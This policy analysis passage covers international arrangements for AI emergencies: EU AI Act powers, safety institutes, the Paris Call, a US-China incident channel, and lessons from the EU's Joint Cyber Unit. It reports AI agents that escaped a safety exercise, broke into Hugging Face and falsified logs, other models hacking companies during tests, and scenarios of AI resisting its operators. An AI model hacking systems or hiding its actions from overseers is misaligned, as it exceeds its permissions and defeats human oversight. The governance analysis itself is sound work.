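A recent case shows why the wording matters. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Human oversight had plainly failed. Whether the case met the narrower definition depends on how hard the agents were to stop, and a foreign government would have had to rely on the company's account of that.

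*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, covers a wider range of possible AI crises. These include financial markets frozen by cascading AI failures, autonomous weapons that misidentify a target, and a simultaneous breakdown at the major AI providers that takes down banks and hospitals. The last would be a disaster, but it resembles a power cut more than an attack, and governments already have general crisis arrangements for such failures.

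*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn definitions into a procedure. Officials would assess an incident against eight criteria, then escalate it to other states, send them an alert, or discard it. They would escalate immediately, without waiting for confirmed harm, if a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a model's weights leave the developer's hands, or if the developer loses control of a model. The idea comes from World Health Organization rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. For other incidents, officials would ask how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires other countries' help, whether it can be undone, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness elsewhere.

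The team then applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state's AI-assisted cyber-espionage, and two led to an alert. The team discarded the other three. One was an alleged plot involving the poison ricin, even though help with such a weapon is an immediate trigger. Another was a case of military targeting, which they discarded because the criteria exclude whatever existing law excludes. The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to an AI system. Gomez and colleagues do not propose a body to receive the escalated cases.

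### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over AI models that no other international institution appears to have. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and sets extra duties for the most capable ones. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, test the model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the EU market.

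On the five-step scale of how much power states hand over, this counts as a limited form of joint command, because member states have given the decision to the Commission. However, the Commission can give orders to companies but not to national response teams. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act requires authorities to respond to a serious incident only if it involves a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications. For general-purpose models, the Commission can choose whether to respond.

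Developers of the most capable models must investigate serious incidents, report them and propose what regulators should do. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. Makers of general-purpose models therefore have most of the reporting duties for now.

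The reporting rules leave out some of the incidents that an emergency body would most need to know about. Gomez and colleagues found that all four of the Act's categories of serious incident require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. Companies therefore don't have to report stolen model weights under the Act itself until someone does damage with them. The Code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches should cover the theft, but only for companies that signed the Code. Under California's law on frontier models, too, stolen weights count as a critical incident only after death, injury or damage to property.

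The Act also does not apply to AI systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service lost control of its own hacking agent, it would not have to report the incident to the Commission.

In a hypothetical case, thieves copy the weights of a French company's model on a Friday and by Sunday are running it in rented data centres in four countries, two of them outside the EU. If the company has signed the Code, it has until Wednesday to report. The Commission could order the company to withdraw its model, but that would inconvenience its customers without affecting the copies. Police in each country would have to shut down the servers, perhaps with help from the taskforce of detectives at Europol. No institution is responsible for explaining to the two countries outside the EU what was running on their territory.

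### Institutes that test but do not respond

National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers, are the nearest thing to a pool of public experts. Ten of them, including offices in the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, France and the European Commission, founded a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as technical organisations in its mission statement. They share research and testing methods, which puts the network on the lowest step of the scale. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

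The members differ widely in access and funding. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute can test leading models before their release, and that no other independent body has this access. The institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If an emergency called for people who had examined the model beforehand, most of them would be in London or at the company that developed it.

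Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on 30 November 2026 that he was opening the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This is the closest any government has come to lending AI specialists on request, though the offer covers model safety in general and does not mention emergencies.

### The Paris Call

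On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting of about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, many by video, that ended with a declaration called the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account. Signatories promised to strengthen early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to set up ways of interrupting them. Governments said they would open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

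The text is much weaker on joint response. Signatories will "study" a specific mechanism for international cooperation, so even the channel for the shared alerts does not exist yet. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency set out no timetable or sanctions.

The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Britain, Japan and the United States, which sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but were not on that list. The EU had no official representative there. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories and argued that companies should have to accept the principles before getting access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.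 If governments adopted that condition, companies would find it much harder to skip the promised alerts.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a narrower arrangement, a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They did not agree on what to call the incidents. In the statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council refers to "AI incidents".

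Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the channel would probably need some dedicated technical staff. One likely trigger, in his view, was an autonomous agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, added that the two leaders should hear quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

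Little of this was settled in public by mid-November. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would discuss the channel in Shenzhen the following week, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, on the eve of the talks, public statements had still not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel would only carry information, even if it worked fully.

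### What the UN and Britain want by 2027

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop, by the following year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with credible independent monitoring. His suggested first steps were common safety standards, a system for assessing risk and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. He also wanted countries to share lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

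An independent overseer could check whether a developer had kept its promises. Guterres did not describe an emergency team, and sharing lessons happens after the event. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments.

Burnham's "Manchester Compact" would be an agreement among the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. It has four aims: humans should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check them, and the public should benefit. Burnham hopes G20 leaders will sign it at a summit in November 2027. He acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

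The compact would help emergency response mainly through prompt reporting. It may also be the hardest of these texts to agree on, because the G20 includes the United States. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

### Three research proposals compared

Researchers have gone further than governments. In September 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists, made "emergency preparedness agreements and institutions" the first of their three recommendations, which are reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They recommended that states agree on the measures needed to prepare for advanced AI, and that an international body bring national safety authorities together. In the short term that body would be a place for dialogue,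 and later it would help to audit safety rules. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also covers research on ways to verify safety claims across borders.

Later proposals have more machinery. The table sets out three of them.

| | Institutes with a crisis role (Wilkinson and colleagues) | International AI Agency | Agreement on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
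| Members | National AI safety institutes, with links between their experts | States, starting from the existing network of institutes | The United States and China, possibly with like-minded countries |
| Powers | A formal mandate to respond at home; draft treaties ready for signature | Set standards, monitor compliance, eventually inspect data centres | Track chips and research; oversee through an executive council |
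| Trigger | Conditions that each government fixes in advance | None, because the work is routine | Training runs and releases above an agreed size |
| Staff | The institutes' own experts, with more public money | The institutes at first; inspectors would come later | The council, together with national institutions |
| Access to models | Shutdown protocols and other technical tools; data that companies agree to share | Company publications, independent tests, remote checks | Advance notice from the other side |

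Wilkinson and colleagues come closest to planning for an emergency. They doubt that states will agree on much before a crisis, because the United States sees no reason to bind its companies and China can't accept outsiders inspecting confidential weights. A crisis might change that quickly, so they want agreements drafted and experts introduced to one another beforehand. Chatham House also suggests using bodies that can act without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write protocols for incidents that cross borders.

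*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. It would grow in five phases. The institutes would first test the newest models, then build structures for sharing data and testing together. Next, states would bring their rules closer together through a series of summits. The institutes could then compare what companies publish with what the rules require, and try out remote monitoring. In the last phase, auditors would visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features built into the chips. These inspectors might catch a dangerous training run early, but they would have no particular task once a model had escaped.

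*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require the most from states because it aims to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability too soon. It would start modestly, with American and Chinese officials getting secure channels and warning each other of large training runs, partly so that neither side mistakes a sudden advance for the start of an attack. A binding agreement with an executive council would go well beyond coordination if both countries complied.

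### Proposals without a body

Several other proposals deal with part of the problem. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a regional "AI crisis liaison network", a technical hotline for Asia and the Pacific that would extend the existing networks of cyber response teams (Tang, 2026). National teams would know whom to call, as they already do for malicious code, and would still decide for themselves how to respond.

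The Future Society's *International AI governance* advocates common reporting, secure information sharing, early warning and coordinated response. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a US-led forum of governments and independent technical experts. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, describes this as better than nothing but notes that Altman left out the UN. It argues for a global agency.

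Gruetzemacher describes the most drastic operations but gives the least detail about who would carry them out. If an AI resisted its operators, governments would first isolate it and watch it closely. In a more serious case, they would coordinate with other countries to shut down networks and deny it computing power. In the most serious cases, they would cut electricity and accept catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. For accidents, such as swarms of trading programs that spiral out of control, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit-breakers like those used by stock exchanges.

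An order to switch off data centres in several countries would need either joint command or extremely fast agreement. Gruetzemacher sets the geopolitics aside but says the alternative to coordination is "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

### From sharing warnings to joint command

The second table places the arrangements on the scale according to what they would ask of states.

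| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Working | Sharing information |
| Paris Call | Signed; alert mechanism still to come | Sharing information |
| US–China channel | Agreed in September | Sharing information |
| Commission's powers under the AI Act | In force | Joint command, but only over companies on the EU market |
| Tang's liaison network | Proposed | Sharing information, perhaps coordinating national actions |
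| Guterres's framework; Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | Common rules, with little on response |
| Institutes with a crisis role | Proposed | Coordinating national actions |
| International AI Agency | Proposed | Standing joint team, for inspection |
| Agreement on superintelligence | Proposed | Sharing at first, later joint command |

Only the last two would be operational in a strong sense, and they would act mostly before an emergency. Few proposals fall in the middle of the scale. The most visible part of the Joint Cyber Unit was sending one country's specialists to help another during an incident. Burnham has made a general offer of such help for AI, but nobody has a worked-out plan for it.

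### Why some want a joint body

The simplest argument for a joint body is that no one is currently responsible for handling AI emergencies. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* lists what is missing: a designated international body, standard reporting protocols, and technical capacity set up in advance. It praises disaster relief because the mechanisms "do not need to be invented in the moment of chaos". The scientists of the International Dialogues similarly warned of catastrophic risks "that could arrive at any time".

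A second argument is that different parties see different parts of an incident. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that a developer may notice the theft of its weights but not what the thieves do with them. Some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services and journalists found them. A joint body could connect reports from developers, intelligence services and journalists, if they were willing to send any.

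*Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (Just Security, 2026) presents a real case as an example of what happens without international coordination. From December 2025 the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, peaking at about 6,700 an hour by the count Gomez and colleagues cite. The case is a good example of harm that crosses borders, but a weaker argument for a joint emergency body, because a single company could have switched the feature off.

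### Why others prefer national response or a hotline

Drastic measures are a matter for national governments. Only a state can lawfully order its power company to cut off a data centre, and a minister will not want to wait for a council in another capital. National measures can also start now. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install circuit-breakers with relatively little political difficulty, whereas nobody knows how long a treaty would take. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states might monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews.

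RAND's *Infinite Potential* simulated a national response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, with participants playing the senior security officials who advise the US president. They found that they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. That would favour a strong national intelligence service over a new committee. Britain faced the same problem in November 2026, when a cyberattack crippled its Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities had not yet worked out who they were.

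Supporters of hotlines make a more limited claim. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but he still saw value in dialogue as a way to build confidence. Triolo expected that an incident line could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protected the sensitive information shared through it.

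A hotline is realistic for two rivals that each have leading developers and their own engineers. It does much less for a country like Sierra Leone, which took part in the Paris meeting. If a stolen model were running in a data centre there, officials in Washington could call to tell the government what was wrong, but the government would still have to find someone who knew how to deal with it.

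## How far the lessons of the Joint Cyber Unit apply to AI

The experts the European Commission needed in 2021 worked for the member states, which would not commit them to a common platform. In an AI emergency, many of the experts would be company staff, and a company's government can forbid it to help foreigners. Some of the member states' reasons for refusing apply more strongly to AI than they did to cyberattacks, and others hardly apply.

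### Governments that guard the model

In October 2021 ministers defended their control over the response to cyberattacks by pointing to each state's sole responsibility for national security. Governments that see advanced AI as a national security matter will probably resist a joint AI body too, and in June 2026 the United States gave strong evidence that it sees AI this way.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off every non-US national from its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security specialists at partner organisations abroad. Anthropic turned off both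 models for all users within a day. Lawfare noted that the US government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported that the government did not publish the order, which by Anthropic's account cites "national security authorities".

The department first let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, then lifted the order on 30 June. The quick reversal suggests that a commercial product with customers around the world is harder to restrict than a national response team.

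Washington has been more consistent in keeping its tests secret. In June Trump asked companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework by early August, then told a handful of invited firms that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. When a nonprofit group sued for the documents, officials withheld the important ones despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

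TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that the White House argued national security tests could contain classified information. That is a good reason to hide a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, but a much weaker reason to hide the rules that companies agree to follow. The secrecy also leaves a foreign government that wants to run compatible tests with no documents to work from. The United States may also be cautious for the same reason intelligence services are, since a government that attacks with a model will not want to tell a joint body exactly what the model can do. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

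The objection about control therefore applies to AI, at least in the United States, which has most of the leading developers. But in 2021 governments also had working teams and networks to protect, so they could fairly complain about duplication. A joint AI body would have much less to duplicate. The Future Society notes that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Most other governments have no advanced model to guard, so they would give up little by joining a common body, though they would also bring less to it.

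### Who knows how the model behaves

Governments held little of the relevant knowledge when OpenAI's agents got out of a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but they still didn't know which model was behind it. The following week, OpenAI said two of its models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

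| Party | What it had in the first days | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs and control of its servers | The identity of the model |
| OpenAI | The models and the test they had escaped from | Control of the victim's systems |
| Companies offering AI models online | Powerful tools for analysing the attack | A way to tell a responder from an attacker |
| Police | A report from Hugging Face | Any public role in containing the attack |

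The third row describes a problem that few people had planned for. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

Because there are only a few main AI developers, a joint body could sign agreements with them more easily than the Joint Cyber Unit could have connected 108 national bodies. It could also protect the developers' time. As a hypothetical example, if 40 engineers knew a failing model well and 30 governments each wanted one of them on the phone, only ten would be left to fix it. If the governments sent their questions through one body, two engineers could answer them and 38 could keep working.

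But a state can pledge only what it has. The Dutch government could have listed its own forensic specialists in a memorandum, but it cannot list OpenAI's engineers. Even a company's promise may not be enough. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU reached an agreement with Anthropic in early June to give ENISA access to Mythos 5. The American order ended that access within days, and the EU had to negotiate with the White House to get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

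The EU was not fully prepared to receive such help either. When OpenAI offered it access to a new model earlier in 2026, the Commission had not decided whether ENISA, its AI Office or its digital policy department would use the model, The Decoder reported. Because ownership is concentrated in so few companies, a joint AI body would be easier to connect than the Joint Cyber Unit but much harder to staff.

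### What the law can compel

The Joint Cyber Unit was based on a recommendation that any government could ignore. For AI, by contrast, the Commission has had enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company that breaks the rules for the most capable models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

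Within weeks, the Commission used these powers to send its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered model security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

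These powers go far beyond what the Joint Cyber Unit would have had, but the Commission has used them at the pace of an investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also hacked into three companies during tests, told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an association of smaller European technology firms complained in July that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack had been "silence". This complaint was a little harsh, since the Commission could not yet impose a fine.

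The Commission also needs people who can check what companies tell it. It acknowledges that most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU, and it plans to set up a European evaluation capacity in 2027. Until then, it will often have to rely on what companies declare about themselves.

American law is the other limit on the Commission's access to AI models. Before August, a Commission spokesperson said that its new powers would secure access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If the US government imposed a similar export ban again, Anthropic could face a European demand to provide a model for testing and an American order to deny foreigners access to it. The company would probably obey the American order and withdraw the model from the European market. That would protect European users but prevent European experts from studying the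 model.

The weak legal basis that held back the Joint Cyber Unit in 2021 is therefore not an obstacle when the Commission deals with companies that sell in the EU, but it is still one when a joint body needs something from a state. The AI Act does not require France to lend its evaluators to Poland, or require the United States to lend any evaluators at all.

### A small group of rivals

The 27 EU member states share a court, a budget and decades of lawmaking, but they could not agree on the Joint Cyber Unit. An agreement between the United States and China would involve one pair of governments, whereas the 27 states form 351 pairs. In the earlier example about leaks, however, each state shared its secret with a partner that might leak it by accident. Between rivals, having fewer members does not reduce the risk of sharing a secret, because the recipient is the government the sender most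 wants to keep it from.

The rivals may need to negotiate less over methods. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how China, the EU and the United States separately arrived at similar mechanisms: judging models by what they can do, stepping up the response as the danger grows, and reporting incidents quickly. Officials who already use similar categories can more easily understand each other's warnings, though they would still have to decide what information the warnings should include.

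A group of allies would have fewer secrets to keep from one another, but it would need the United States for access to most of the leading models. In 2026 the G7 governments discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase other countries' fears of being left behind, and notes that the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals, often with AI companies as parties. According to Uuk, European officials hope that the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, will make a wider agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress on global rules would take time.

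A few AI powers are probably more likely than the EU was to agree to warn one another, but they seem less likely to agree on shared staff or access to each other's models. The US–China channel fits this pattern, since it would only carry information.

### One model, many countries

Pooling experts works like insurance and covers only a fraction of the need when every state is in trouble at once. AI makes such simultaneous emergencies more likely, because companies and ministries in many countries may depend on the same few models. In a harmless version of this in June 2026, two models stopped working for all users worldwide after an order from one government. The European Commission now warns that Europe could remain a user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off".

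If a model that runs on its developer's computers starts to behave dangerously, visiting experts can do even less than in a common cyberattack. The developer can correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once, much as the emergency fix for the programming language PHP worked for every government. Other countries mainly need a fast warning and a way to keep their hospitals and banks running while the model is off.

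A stolen model is different, because its developer cannot switch off the copies, and the shortage of technicians and police returns in full.

Responders' own AI tools could also fail. Hugging Face's analysts used AI agents to read logs, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. If response teams across Europe came to depend on the same two or three commercial models, a single outage or change in safeguards could leave them all without their best tool at once. The lesson about common shocks, which applies to responders as well as victims, carries over to AI more clearly than any other.

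### How much one failure can prove

The Joint Cyber Unit is one stalled proposal in an unusual legal order, so it is weak evidence for any rule about designing joint bodies. It might have stalled however well the Commission had drafted it. Chatham House (2026) argues that lasting arrangements usually follow a disaster. Governments agreed on nuclear safety norms after Chernobyl and set up the Financial Stability Board after the banking crisis of 2007–08. On that view, the Commission's mistake was mostly that it proposed the unit at the wrong time.

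Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a partial test of whether a crisis could have saved the Commission's design for the unit. The invasion frightened European governments, but they chose an emergency fund and private responders instead. The test is only partial because no cyberattack on the scale of Chernobyl had hit the EU.

States did pool resources in two other cases, the Cyber Rapid Response Teams and the detectives at Europol, while the German-led military centre has moved slowly. Five lessons for a joint AI body follow from these few cases, though some lessons are better supported than others.

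#### Settle command in law first

Governments agreed to let a central body choose between countries requesting the same help once the Cyber Solidarity Act had set the criteria. The Commission's plan for the Joint Cyber Unit had not done so. Decisions in an AI emergency would be more drastic. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says effective response depends on clear authority to take disruptive steps, such as disabling an application. States would have to write down who may order a company to withdraw a model, who hears the company's appeal and who compensates its customers after a false alarm.

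Writing this into law takes time that an emergency may not allow. The Cyber Solidarity Act took 20 months from proposal to signature, even though EU states negotiate laws together all year round. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. That agency's statute took effect in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953. An article in Just Security replied to Altman that the world could not wait through the decade of ratification that the agency had required. That overstates the delay, but even three years is a long time when developers release new models every few months.

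States could legislate only for the few drastic powers and start exchanging warnings at once, much as EU-CyCLONe worked voluntarily before the law gave it tasks.

#### Leave out the early veto

The Joint Cyber Unit could not launch without the Council's endorsement, whereas the first six governments in the Cyber Rapid Response Teams could start without waiting for anyone else. An AI body could also begin with the states that sign, and hold its first general review after two or three years.

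This lesson has the weakest support of the five. Work on the unit faded before the governments had a report to endorse or reject, and without the veto more of them might have stayed out from the start. In AI, one country can also have a veto in practice, even if the rules don't give it one. If a joint body began without the United States, American developers might not be allowed to talk to it.

#### Begin with willing people who do the same job

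Europol's taskforce worked because detectives who needed one another's help sat in the same office every day. The closest equivalent to them in AI is the staff of the national safety institutes. Testers from four or five countries could examine the same model in the same month and spend part of each year in one another's offices, so that by the time of an emergency they would know whose results to trust.

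Testers cannot seize a server or warn a hospital, though, and a group that starts with one profession may stay that way, as Europol's taskforce largely has. The group could reduce this risk by inviting police and national response teams to its exercises from the first year, before habits form. Choosing only willing states also leaves out countries like Sierra Leone, which would need the help most.

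#### Share analysis before staff

During an attack that hits all member states, one good analysis can save more work than a pool of visiting teams can do. Governments also have to contribute less to a shared analysis, because they keep their experts at home. For example, a joint body could have studied the Hugging Face logs for everyone, since other platforms needed to know which traces to look for.

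Sharing analysis of AI models is difficult because governments increasingly treat it as secret. In June 2026 White House officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing institute, to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some caution is reasonable. A report on malicious code mostly helps defenders, but a detailed report on how a model can be made to help with a biological weapon could serve as instructions. A joint body would have to withhold the method and share only which model to withdraw, which accounts to block and how sure the testers are. Some governments will not act on conclusions they cannot check, so a few testers from each member state would need to see the full report.

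#### Fix developers' duties in advance

The Commission planned to involve private companies only in the last six months of its schedule for the Joint Cyber Unit. Following the same order for AI would be a serious mistake, because a joint body cannot wait until an emergency to start negotiating for access to a developer's records.

The duties could require a developer to keep its logs for a fixed period, have someone on call at all hours who can switch a model off, and let a designated team test the model within hours of an alert. They could also require it to give approved responders accounts on which the safeguards do not block the analysis of an attack. Such accounts would have solved Hugging Face's problem.

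Attackers would especially want to steal such accounts, so the body would have to keep them few and watch them closely. The more serious objection is that a developer's own government can cancel the developer's duties to foreigners overnight, as ENISA found in June. The Commission plans to publish a guide by the end of 2026 on how European organisations can get access to advanced models for cybersecurity, including what to do if a company or a foreign government withdraws that access. The guide will not place new obligations on developers.

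Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. A joint body could do the same, and nobody could switch that model off from abroad. It would probably be less capable than the best commercial models, and if its weights were public, attackers could download it too.
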